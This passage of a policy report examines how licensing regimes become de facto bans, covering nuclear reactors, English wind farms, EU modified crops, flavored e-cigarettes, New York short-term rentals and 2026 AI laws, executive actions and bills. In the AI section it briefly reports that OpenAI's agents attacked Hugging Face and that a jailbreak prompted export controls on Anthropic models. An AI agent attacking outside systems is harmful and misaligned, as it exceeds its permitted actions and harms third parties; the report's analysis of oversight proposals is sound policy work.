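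But a construction permit does not guarantee that a plant will be built. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned utility behind Clinch River, has announced no construction date and is still negotiating who will share the costs, as World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports. Dow has not decided whether to build its plant. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and would still need an operating license, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). A company can sensibly finish its design before it commits billions of dollars, so a few months of waiting is weak evidence that something other than licensing is holding back construction. If several permit holders are still waiting in 2030, though, it will be hard to blame slow approvals.

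A reactor of the Clinch River type is already under construction at Darlington in Ontario. If the Canadian plant opens on budget and American ones do not follow, differences in regulation and financing will be more plausible explanations than the design.

Critics worry that the NRC is giving up safety for speed. The agency has been losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks." In November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of its advisory committee on reactor safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the rule, under which the committee would stop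 regularly reviewing the agency's safety research and concentrate on issues that are "novel or noteworthy." A deadline can make a review faster or shallower, and outsiders may not be able to tell which until something goes wrong.

### Accidents avoided and deaths from other fuels

American reactors have an excellent safety record. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and researchers have not established any deaths from the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial plant. The rules surely deserve some of the credit, especially those on training and equipment that the NRC wrote after 1979. But when a rule keeps a utility from building a reactor, the utility usually burns coal or gas instead, which causes deaths from air pollution.

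*Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated from European data that air pollution causes about 24.5 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 2.8 for each terawatt-hour from gas. For nuclear power, the total including accidents was below 0.1. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it with coal would cause around 190 extra deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 22. These numbers are rough. The range for coal runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times as much, and modern American coal plants are cleaner than older ones.

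The number of accidents that the rules prevented is unknown, but a rough estimate can use assumptions that deliberately favor the rules. If stricter rules cut the yearly chance of a meltdown at each of a hundred reactors from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, they would prevent nine meltdowns a century. Suppose one in ten meltdowns breached the containment building, and each breach eventually killed 10,000 people, more than twice the 4,000 deaths that a United Nations expert group projected among the people most exposed to the Chernobyl disaster. The rules would then save an average of 90 lives a year.

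If the same rules had also stopped a single reactor from replacing a coal plant, or five from replacing gas plants, the extra pollution would have killed more people than the rules saved. A much deadlier accident would change the result, and some estimates for Chernobyl run to tens of thousands of deaths. The calculation also leaves out the cost of evacuating a region for decades, which would strengthen the case for the rules, and the climate damage from fossil fuels, which would weaken it.

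Licensing is responsible for deaths from pollution only to the extent that it kept reactors from being built. Utilities canceled over a hundred reactors, but they did not need many of them once demand slowed, so no coal was burned in their place. If licensing was decisive for only ten, and coal plants replaced them, it would still have caused about 1,900 deaths a year for as long as those plants ran. Rules that made existing reactors safer were probably well worth having. Delays and late design changes that kept new reactors from replacing coal probably caused more deaths than they prevented, though no hearing examined those deaths, which were scattered among millions of people with heart and lung disease.

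## What do wind farms, modified crops, vaping products and short-term rentals show?

Reactors take so long to plan and build that many other things change in the meantime, which makes the effect of a rule hard to isolate. Wind farm applications and holiday rental listings can change within months of a new rule, so its effect is somewhat easier to see. In each of the four cases below, critics accused a government of banning something it still allowed on paper. They were largely right about English wind farms, modified crops in Europe and sweet-flavored e-cigarettes in the United States, but mostly wrong about short-term rentals in New York.

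### Onshore wind in England

On June 18, 2015, the British government set two conditions for approving any new wind turbine in England, as Hansard's *Written Statements* (2015) records. First, a local or neighborhood plan had to mark the area as suitable for wind energy, and a map showing that the area was windy was not enough. Second, the council had to consult residents and be satisfied that the developer had fully addressed their concerns and won their backing. The government said it wanted local people to have the final say.

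A developer could do little to meet either condition. Only a council or a neighborhood group could mark an area. Windemer (2023) checked the plans of every English planning authority and found that about 10 percent had marked one, while none of the 2,990 neighborhood plans she reviewed had. Some councils thought their landscape was unsuitable or said they lacked the staff, and one official said that many avoided the subject in case it delayed the rest of the plan, including housing. Local backing was also hard to prove. The UK government acknowledged in its *Policy statement on onshore wind* (2024) that councils had often treated any opposition as a reason to refuse.

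Between 2009 and 2014, developers applied to build 1,232 turbines at 282 English sites and won approval for 159 wind farms with 737 turbines. Between 2016 and 2022, they applied to build 20 turbines at 14 sites and won approval for 12 wind farms with 21 turbines, eight of which they had proposed before the rules changed. Nobody applied in 2019, according to figures the MP Meg Hillier cited in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

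The approval rate rose from 56 to 86 percent while the industry nearly disappeared, probably because developers with poor chances stopped applying. The periods overlap slightly because some later approvals were for older applications.

Windemer's conclusion that 90 percent of planning authorities could not approve a new wind farm is a little too strong, because a few of them approved turbines anyway. Bristol had marked no areas for wind energy but approved single turbines in 2017 and 2020, both with a good deal of local support. In the 2020 case, the council's own officers warned that opponents might challenge the approval in court. A popular single turbine could be approved, but a company planning a large wind farm would not want to spend years preparing an application when even an approval might be challenged in court.

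Onshore wind faced subsidy cuts as well as the planning rules. On the same day in 2015, the energy department announced that it would close its main subsidy scheme to new onshore wind in April 2016, a year early. It said enough wind farms were already on the way to meet its 2020 targets and that it was "appropriate to curtail further deployment." Applications would probably have fallen sharply even without the planning conditions. Bolsover, in Derbyshire, cited the funding changes as one reason it had not marked any areas for wind.

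Two later comparisons help separate the effect of England's planning conditions from that of losing subsidies. Subsidies returned in 2021, but English applications did not recover. Thrive Renewables (2024), a company that invests in wind farms, reported ten in 2022 and seven in 2023, all of them to replace old turbines or to supply a particular customer. Scotland had also lost the subsidy but did not have England's planning conditions, and developers submitted 46 applications there in 2023.

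In September 2023 the government softened the wording, requiring developers to address residents' concerns "appropriately" instead of "fully". The law firm DLA Piper (2024) thought this made little practical difference. Labour won the July 2024 election and abolished both conditions within days. Developers submitted 45 applications in the year to March 2026, the most in a decade, according to LBC's *England hits ten-year high in onshore wind farm applications*. The capacity they proposed rose from about 9 megawatts a month before the election to about 36.

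Most of the new English projects are small. The Cypriot newspaper Politis' *«Παιχνίδι» ξανά με την αιολική ενέργεια στην Αγγλία* gives an average of 8 megawatts in England and 59 in Scotland. Since the repeal, developers have proposed 438 megawatts in England and 5,280 in Scotland, or about 55 and 89 projects at those averages. The number of English projects has risen from about a seventh of the Scottish total to about three-fifths. England's proposed capacity is still far lower, so the planning rules cannot explain most of that gap. Scotland has more open, windy land, and English developers may also need time to prepare larger projects. A wind farm takes four to nine years from first plans to operation, so few of the new projects can be generating electricity yet.

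The government never formally banned turbines (Full Fact, *What does the Chancellor mean when she talks about ending ‘ban’*, 2024), but the planning conditions were very probably a de facto ban on new commercial wind farms from 2021 to 2024. Between 2016 and 2021, the loss of subsidies alone might have stopped most projects.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

In the late 1990s, a company could sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union once the crop had passed a safety assessment and received approval. But the EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and August 2003, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, which is written from the point of view of farmers who favor the technology. The law had not changed, and companies still had applications pending.

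In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, pointed to more than 30 modified food and feed products it had approved. But those approvals did not show that a company applying in 2001 had any chance of getting an answer.

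A WTO panel found in September 2006 that the EU had applied "a general de facto moratorium" from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, explains that the moratorium was general because it affected every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member countries, the Commission or both had blocked approvals, partly by failing to act.

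Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to stop approvals until the EU had agreed on a stricter system. Pausing approvals while writing better rules is reasonable, but announcing the pause and setting an end date would have let companies plan. By denying that it had paused anything, the EU also avoided defending the decision.

The ruling was narrow. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay, and found that it broke the EU's duty to complete its approval procedures without undue delay. It also found undue delay for 24 of 27 individual products. It dismissed the other claims against the moratorium, and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* notes that governments might still be able to justify a moratorium in other circumstances.

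The panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium because the EU approved a genetically modified product after the WTO set up the panel in August 2003. The complaint may have hastened that approval, but governments waiting for stricter rules would have had reason to resume approvals once those rules were in place. Some companies still faced open bans in six countries, which had prohibited particular products that the EU had already approved. The panel found that these bans lacked the risk assessments that trade law required.

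This was a de facto ban on new modified crops. The cause is unusually clear because companies had applied and were waiting, so they had not lost interest in Europe.

### Flavored e-cigarettes in the United States

An American company needs the FDA's authorization to sell a new e-cigarette. Under a 2009 law on tobacco products, the company has to show that selling the product would be appropriate for protecting public health. The FDA weighs the smokers who might switch to it against the people, especially teenagers, who might start using nicotine because of it.

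By January 2025 the FDA had authorized 34 e-cigarettes, 30 tobacco-flavored and four menthol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. It had authorized none that tasted of fruit, candy or dessert. Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes* reports that the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, said the agency had refused more than 26 million applications for flavored products. The figure is a poor guide to how many companies the FDA turned away, because one company can apply for thousands of combinations of flavor, strength and bottle size.

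Two makers of sweet-flavored products challenged the FDA's refusals, and a federal appeals court overturned them as arbitrary. On April 2, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the appeals court was wrong, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. The justices told the appeals court to reconsider whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the companies' marketing plans, because the court had used the wrong standard to decide that question.

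The ruling largely upheld the FDA's refusals, but it did not stop people from buying sweet flavors. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, manufacturers sell thousands of unauthorized products in the United States. The campaign wants tougher enforcement, so it has reason to emphasize the problem, and a count of products does not show how much people buy. Even so, if the FDA had authorized only 34 products, it could hardly have examined most of those on sale.

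Weak demand cannot explain why there were no legal versions of these products, because manufacturers would not keep supplying illegal ones if nobody wanted them. By the three-part test, the system was a strict license for tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes and, at least until January 2025, a de facto ban on sweet-flavored ones.

It is harder to say whether the ban protected anyone. Teenagers probably found sweet flavors harder to get than they would have in an open market. But the companies that obeyed the FDA lost their sales, while those that ignored it kept selling unchecked products. The campaign proposes seizing the illegal products. Authorizing a few sweet flavors would be another way to shrink the illegal trade, though it could attract more teenagers to vaping.

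### Short-term rentals in New York City

New York's Local Law 18 took effect in September 2023. It requires anyone who rents out a home for less than 30 days to register with the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement, and it bars platforms such as Airbnb from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. The Broadsheet's *Prevalence of Short-Term Rentals in Lower Manhattan Drops as New Law* reports that landlords and the boards of apartment buildings can add their properties to a list of buildings where such stays are prohibited.

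Registration under the law is really a license, because the city can refuse it. The city has denied 65 applications for rent-regulated apartments. In fiscal year 2026 it also revoked registrations for the first time, all 17 of them held by hosts who had made false statements, according to the NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Yorkers registered to host surpassed 3500 for first time*.

The market shrank almost at once. The city had over 22,000 short-term listings in August 2023, according to Business Insider, and about 3,500 registered hosts in June 2026, according to CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown*. Skift's *Takeaways From NYC’s Near-Ban on Airbnb* (2024) reported that Airbnb's short-term listings fell by 83 percent in the year to July 2024. Although the first comparison is between listings and hosts, both suggest a fall of more than four-fifths.

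Many of the vanished listings were illegal long before Local Law 18. Since the late 1960s, New York has allowed stays of under 30 days in ordinary homes only for up to two guests who share the home with a permanent occupant. An owner who rented out a whole empty apartment by the night was breaking an explicit ban that the city had not managed to enforce. Local Law 18 made the ban enforceable by requiring platforms to refuse illegal bookings, so inspectors no longer had to find each illegal host.

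Local Law 18 does not meet the test for a de facto ban, because it openly prohibits renting out a whole apartment for a few nights, and thousands of people who share their homes with guests have registered. The paperwork has probably deterred some hosts who would have qualified, but we can't tell how many from the fall in listings.

The city council hoped that the law would return apartments to long-term tenants and hold down rents. *The impact of new short-term rental regulations on New York City*, a forecast by the UPGO research group at McGill University, estimated that strict enforcement of similar rules would return 8,700 homes. The forecast started from 56,800 daily listings, more than twice the number in August 2023, so the true figure may be lower. Even 8,700 homes would add only about a quarter of 1 percent to the city's roughly 3.7 million, which would be hard to detect in average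 rents.

After a year of New York City's short-term rental law, Business Insider found its effect on affordability unclear. Later figures have not settled the question. The blog datastream, in *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, says that rents have risen 11 percent in three years. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC’s short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* emphasizes that rents kept rising and vacancy rates did not change. But rents might have risen more without the law. A better test would compare neighborhoods that had many short-term rentals with similar ones that had few.

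The evidence that visitors moved to hotels is somewhat stronger. Hotel revenue per available room rose 10.1 percent in New York between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, compared with 2.5 percent in the other 24 largest American markets. The timing is consistent with such a shift, though other factors may have contributed. Airbnb projects that the boroughs outside Manhattan could lose $1.6 billion in visitor spending. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but visitors probably do spend less in areas with few hotels.

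The law was still in force in 2026. According to datastream, the chairs of the city council refused a request for a month of exceptions to it that year because they feared for tenants' housing.

### Applications the FDA may not receive

Congress can also close a licensing route by controlling an agency's budget. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application. Section 734 of the House of Representatives' spending bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the FDA to spend money on receiving such applications for research that deliberately creates or alters a human embryo with an inheritable genetic change. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains that the bill would also prevent any such application from taking effect. Without that clause, the FDA's silence might have counted as permission, because a drug trial can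 normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The ban would appear only in the budget bill, while the drug laws would still describe how to apply. But such budget provisions usually expire with the fiscal year, so Congress has to decide regularly whether to renew them.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Route | Fall in activity | Duration | Displacement | Cause of reversal |
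|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind in England | Approval depended on councils' plans and local backing | From 737 turbines approved in 2009–14 to 21 in 2016–22 | Nine years | Unclear, though Scotland stayed open | New government |
| Modified crops in the EU | Withheld decisions | No new crops approved | Four to five years | Farmers in other countries kept growing them | Trade complaint, stricter rules or both |
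| Sweet-flavored e-cigarettes in the US | A standard that no applicant met | None authorized by January 2025 | No end by January 2025 | Illegal products | None by January 2025 |
| Short-term rentals in New York | Registration that platforms must enforce | From over 22,000 listings to about 3,500 registered hosts | Since September 2023 | Probably hotels | None by 2026 |

The number of refusals was again a poor measure of how strict the rules were. English councils refused few wind farms, the EU left applications for modified crops undecided, and the FDA's millions of refusals for vaping products mostly reflect how many products one company can list.

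In both England and the EU, earlier permissions stayed valid. Existing turbines kept running, and their owners could replace them without meeting the new conditions. European companies could generally keep selling products that the EU had already approved. Totals that included these turbines and products therefore did not show that newcomers were shut out.

Displacement seems to depend on how easily people can hide the activity. E-cigarettes are small and easy to import and sell illegally, while a wind farm is impossible to hide. Hosts can easily hide an illegal rental from an inspector but not from the platform that takes the booking, so New York succeeded once it regulated the platforms. The FDA has no similar way to control every shop that sells e-cigarettes.

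Where a ban ended, the pressure came at least partly from outside the licensing system. Planners told Windemer that the English rules were too strict, but the rules stayed until a new party won power. Foreign governments took the EU to the WTO. Two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern, and in the European one the authorities may have been ready to resume approvals anyway.

All four cases are included because someone called them a ban, a near-ban or a moratorium. People rarely use those words for licenses that most applicants can get, such as a license to drive a truck or open a restaurant, so the cases can show how a licensing rule stops an activity but not how often licensing rules do so. They may also make such bans look easier to reverse than they are, because an activity that resumes gives clear evidence of what the rule prevented, while one that never started may leave no record.

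## Which AI laws, bills and government actions require permission or come close to it?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a frontier model. China requires companies to get permission before offering a chatbot to the public, and has granted it to hundreds of services. The American government came close to licensing in June 2026, when it used export controls to force two models from the AI company Anthropic off the market. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing system. Several bills in Congress would create a license or a power to block releases, but none has passed.

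### Duties to notify, publish and report

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of computation without the European Commission's consent, but it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. The Act presumes that such a model could cause harm across the whole EU market, so the developer also has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

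The Act will be stricter about high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company will have to show that the system meets the Act's standards. In most cases the company will make this assessment itself, so it won't have to wait for an official's approval.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on its risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

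New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to judge the risk themselves and would have faced penalties if they were wrong. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, though New York also requires large developers to register with the state.

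Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, and all three state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to identify funding they could withhold, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states." He was right that the order did not repeal any state law, but a state that loses a lawsuit or a federal grant may still drop or weaken its law.

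These laws mostly require registration and reporting, and there is little sign that they have kept any large developer from working. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models in the first half of 2026, while California's law was in force. The paperwork also costs little for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. A company has to assess the security of such a service and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Chinese term for this requirement means "filing," but it is a license by this report's definitions because the company cannot open the service to the public until officials accept the filing.

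Technical guidance from 2024 told companies to write at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers were acceptable. Companies also had to show that the model refused most of the questions it should refuse and did not refuse too many harmless ones. A company that fails can adjust its filters and test again.

The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. So by the three-part test, the system is a strict license rather than a de facto ban. But the total does not show how many companies gave up or never applied, or whether a foreign company would be accepted.

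China's experience is also weak evidence about a license based on catastrophic risk. Much of the Chinese assessment concerns political content, which a company can filter. A company would find it much harder to show that its model would not help somebody build a biological weapon. The rules also exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, so developers can train and test a model without permission.

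### The June 2 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected organizations. The White House then began drafting an executive order on frontier models. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a May draft that would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release.

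The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was milder. It set up a voluntary process with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using criteria that the government had 60 days to write.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners," which it selects together with the government.
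4. A broader release follows.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, took this as evidence that the administration was committed to voluntary cooperation. The accounting firm EY thought a mandatory process would probably need an act of Congress anyway.

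But the sentence only prevented officials from using that section of the order to create a license. It did not affect any powers they already had under other laws.

### Two models taken off the market

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them.

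On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

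The government worried that people without approval could use the jailbreak to reach Fable 5's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay is reasonable for this purpose, since defenders need time to fix their software before attackers get a powerful new tool. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it had not received detailed written support for the government's concerns.

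The conditions for lifting the controls were a bigger problem. Anthropic could do little to speed up work on the government's own computers. White House officials also told WIRED at first that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. If it was, and officials had insisted on it, the directive would have become a de facto ban on Anthropic's best models.

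They settled for much less. On June 26 the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

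For those 18 days the directive was an explicit ban on foreign users, but its effect on Americans fits the three-part test. The law still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, the company could not do so in practice, and the directive was the cause. Transformer argued that the government knew this would happen and wanted the models offline for everyone. That is plausible, since officials had already asked for a full withdrawal, but it is an inference about their motives. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have checked its customers' nationality and restored access for Americans.

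The controls also harmed customers. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued the federal government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what legal basis he had. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on July 1 that the government had lifted the controls without ever explaining them.

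### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next family of models, GPT-5.6, to everyone. Instead, on June 26, it gave access to a small group of organizations vetted by the White House, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and told staff that the company hoped to find a more sustainable approach for future launches. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

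In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework called for in the June order, but it declined to publish it. The public, and possibly smaller companies, therefore cannot see what the framework requires.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a license that Congress never authorized. The think tank says the government's request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It also worries that secret rules let a president favor companies he likes. His team could choose which organizations count as trusted partners, or hold back one company's model while a competitor released its own.

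The center is a progressive group and a frequent critic of the president, but people with quite different politics made similar complaints. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own 2025 AI plan, said the rules for getting approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself," as Lau and colleagues report. He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest too. Transformer said a licensing system might be necessary but called this one the worst version because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already on sale.

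The sequence of events is the strongest evidence for the charge. One developer refused a request and lost access to its market within days. Two weeks later, another received a request, complied, and released its model widely only after officials agreed. The FDIC's pause letters to banks had similarly turned a duty to notify into a need for permission.

It is less certain that a standing license exists. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and two cases in one summer could reflect alarm about particular hacking abilities. The administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had been trying to label a supply chain risk since February, so the June directive may reflect that dispute more than AI policy. The text of the August framework would settle much of this.

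The episode was closer to a license than to a ban, because both companies had their models on general release within three weeks of the government's intervention. But a developer planning its next model now has to allow for a delay of unknown length, on grounds it cannot read in advance. That makes both T and p in the applicant's calculation above harder to estimate, probably most of all for a small developer without contacts in Washington.

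The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It suggests that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that he discloses the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The main bipartisan proposal in the House began as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released it two days after the June order. The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*,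 states could still have regulated models after their release.

The later version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), keeps the reporting and audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an "emergency order" against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use matters because a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

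In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. He hoped for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its terms, which Reuters reported in September from unnamed sources. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September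 the negotiators had not published a text or agreed on who would run the safety tests.

Amodei proposed something similar in June in response to the executive order. He wanted mandatory third-party testing, after which governments could block high-risk releases. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and AI systems that improve themselves without human help. Anthropic would be subject to these tests, so the proposal is some evidence that a large developer thinks it could pass them. Stigler's theory would also predict such a proposal, since an established company can afford tests that a newcomer might not be able to. The proposal alone cannot show which motive matters more.

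An older Senate bill is worded more like a licensing requirement. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action on it since it was referred to committee that month. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, and nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting the bill's requirements for developers. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

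The program would put each system through classified tests, including sophisticated attempts to break its safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks, according to CongressDocket. The developer would have to take part and hand over information about the model, but the bill does not appear to make release depend on a good result. If so, it would require testing but not a license. It could still cause long delays if the department had a backlog and developers waiting for a test did not count as having complied.

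Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill on September 23, 2026 (H.R. 10538 in the House). It contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system.

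The permanent ban would cover developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors narrowed this definition during drafting. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could easily be modified to do so.

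The bill bans superintelligence openly, so this part is not a de facto ban. The scope of the ban is less clear. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring instead lists similar abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence itself, including breaking into secured computers and speeding up AI research.

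The difference could matter a great deal, because current models can already do some of these things. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' press release, which says that AI models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If any one of these abilities were enough, the permanent ban could cover models that companies are selling today, and few frontier models would be left to license. The ban would be much narrower if officials required a high level of ability or let developers remove dangerous capabilities under supervision. The September summary mentions such supervised removal.

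The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would stop work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

That makes the pause a conditional ban, and developers could do nothing to meet the condition. California's law on new reactors also depended on a federal decision, which had not come almost fifty years later. Staffing a department is much easier than finding a permanent site for nuclear waste, but Congress would have to fund the department and officials would have to write rules on a difficult subject, and either could take years. A president who did not want AI development to resume could prolong the pause by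 leaving posts empty, though one who did would have good reason to hurry.

The licensing system would replace the pause. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorization to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

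This resembles the old two-step licensing of nuclear reactors. A developer would spend most of its money training the model before learning whether it could release it, and officials could discover new hazards in the meantime. But a developer can often retrain or restrict a finished model far more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a reactor. Whether the system worked as a strict license or a de facto ban would depend mainly on whether any developer could meet the standard for final approval, which the department would write later.

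Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It was still in committee in November.

### How the proposals compare

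| Proposal | Models covered | Who decides | Test | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may proceed |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | The government, subject to a federal court | Whether the model is unsafe | The developer can probably proceed |
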